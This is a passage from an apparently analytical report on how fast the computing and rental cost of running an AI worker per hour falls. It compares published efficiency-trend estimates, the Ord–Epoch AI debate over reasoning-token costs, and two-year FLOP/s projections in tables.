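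The price per finished task is more useful than the price per token for costing a worker-hour, but Zhu found no reliable trend in it. The price rises 36% a year in the series starting in April 2025, rises 120% in the one starting in September 2025, and falls 38% in the one starting in March 2026. The uncertainty intervals for all three rates include zero, and Zhu withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that Zhu applied token counts from one set of measurements, made in July or August 2026, to every earlier month. The series also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they can't confirm or refute the study's 13-fold rate.

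| Source | What gets cheaper | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Training compute to match an earlier model | 16 to 60 |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Parameters for a given reasoning score | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 |
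| Gundlach and colleagues, open models, hardware removed | Computing for the same run | about 3 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | Coding task at a given score | 64 |
| Zhu | Average token at a given capability | 1.7 |

The 3-fold rate fits the FLOP requirement best because it is based on finished work and excludes chip prices and most of the seller's margin. It combines the savings from fewer tokens, fewer FLOP per token and better serving software, without showing how much each contributes.

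### Whether longer reasoning is a lasting cost

All of these rates are for a fixed level of ability. An employer who always uses the best available model has instead seen costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. This range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven such models. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress disappeared when the researchers held the cost of the run constant.

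Toby Ord argues that this cost will last. Developers have increasingly improved their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. In Ord's view, this mostly teaches a model to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for more tokens to benefit. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

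He also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the improvement from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

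Epoch AI agreed that new abilities often come with long outputs but disputed that they stay expensive. Once a model can do a task, developers can distil it into a smaller one and train it to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI put the overall fall in cost at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Ord's cost figures came from models that were the best available at release, so they couldn't show this later decline.

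Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and because better training methods can change how quickly scores rise with computing. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method of reinforcement learning raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for each tenfold increase in computing.

Epoch AI suspects that general agentic work requires some minimum number of parameters, however good the distillation, which would limit how far the compute requirement can fall. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so part of the measured reduction in compute may not carry over to real jobs.

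Epoch AI has the better argument about any particular task. Ord's highest estimate for o3 was $350 per worker-hour, compared with $120 for an engineer. If the cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, it would drop below the engineer's in six to eight months. Even at the 40% annual decline that Zhu found for tokens, it would take about two years. Ord's point still holds for an employer who moves on to harder work whenever a better model appears, because that employer always pays the initial price. A chip shortage would widen the gap between that employer's costs and those of an employer who keeps the same tasks. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models, especially for long agent tasks, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

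Part of the rise in computing use at the frontier comes from models taking on larger tasks, which doesn't increase the computing needed per worker-hour. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more computing on the same task. A model that takes on a week-long project should use more tokens than one that fixes a single bug, just as a person would spend more hours on it.

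Ord estimated that the tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, or 5.2-fold a year. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, so the tasks became about 4,000 times as long. Tokens per worker-hour therefore grew only about 25-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. This is a rough average, and growth was probably faster after reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

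### Two years from 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The requirement after n years is:

F(n) = F(0) × (t / g)^n

F(0) is the starting figure of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The variable g is the yearly efficiency gain on a fixed task, including any saving in the tokens that task needs. The variable t is the yearly growth in tokens per worker-hour from harder work or more thorough reasoning. Counting shorter reasoning in both g and t would overstate the improvement.

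The table shows the results after two years for g = 3 and g = 6. It holds the price per FLOP constant, so the cost changes in proportion to the computing power required. The last column shows how many workers the chips in Epoch AI's 2025 count could then run, compared with 7 million at the start.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in token use per year | FLOP/s per worker | Rent per worker-hour | Workers on the same chips |
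|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | none | 5.6 × 10^12 | 6 cents | 63 million |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 2.2 × 10^13 | 26 cents | 16 million |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 × 10^14 | $1.61 | 2.5 million |
| 6-fold | none | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2 cents | 250 million |
| 6-fold | 2-fold | 5.6 × 10^12 | 6 cents | 63 million |
| 6-fold | 5-fold | 3.5 × 10^13 | 40 cents | 10 million |

The requirement falls whenever t is less than g and stays the same when they are equal. In dollars, the break-even condition is:

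t × p = g

Here p is the factor by which the price of a FLOP changes each year. If chips' performance per dollar improves by 30% a year and rents fall to match, p is 1 / 1.3. With a 3-fold yearly efficiency gain, token use can then grow up to 3.9-fold a year before the cost of a worker-hour rises. But H100 rents rose 35% between January and autumn 2026. If p is 1.35, token use can grow only 2.2-fold.

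A 6-fold gain is optimistic for inference. It is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for training and is near the top of the 90% interval for open models on GPQA Diamond. Fivefold growth in token use also looks too high, because it is the growth per task in Ord's figures, which isn't adjusted for tasks getting longer. With the historical average token growth of 1.6-fold and a 3-fold gain, the requirement after two years would be 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s and the rent would be 16 cents.

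Token use for routine work may hardly have grown. SemiAnalysis's analyst tasks in 2026 needed no more fully processed tokens per worker-hour than METR's software tasks did in 2025, but the tasks and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Using fewer FLOP also doesn't always lower the rent, because memory often limits agents with long contexts more than arithmetic does. The projection assumes that memory use per worker falls as fast as arithmetic.

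### What progress does to a brain-based estimate

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is based on evidence about neurons and synapses, which better language models don't change. Applying the same formula to it therefore doesn't show that a brain-equivalent worker will need only 10^14 in two years. The price and training studies measure how quickly the computing needed for a task falls once software can already do it. No software can yet do everything a brain can, so there is no starting amount of computing from which to measure a decline.

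But an AI worker can need less than 10^15 FLOP/s, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. If a future system did every human job with 10^14 FLOP/s, his estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough would still be correct, but it would no longer be a useful guide to what a worker costs.

The first system that can do a whole job might also need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. That would show that its software was inefficient and would be no reason to raise the estimate for the brain. Suppose it needed 10^17 FLOP/s, which would cost $280 an hour at full chip speed. If the job and chip rents stayed the same and software efficiency tripled every year, the cost would fall to a wage of $25 an hour in about 2.2 years and to the brain-based estimate of $2.80 an hour in about 4.2 years. If efficiency grew 6-fold a year, these would take about 1.3 and 2.6 years.
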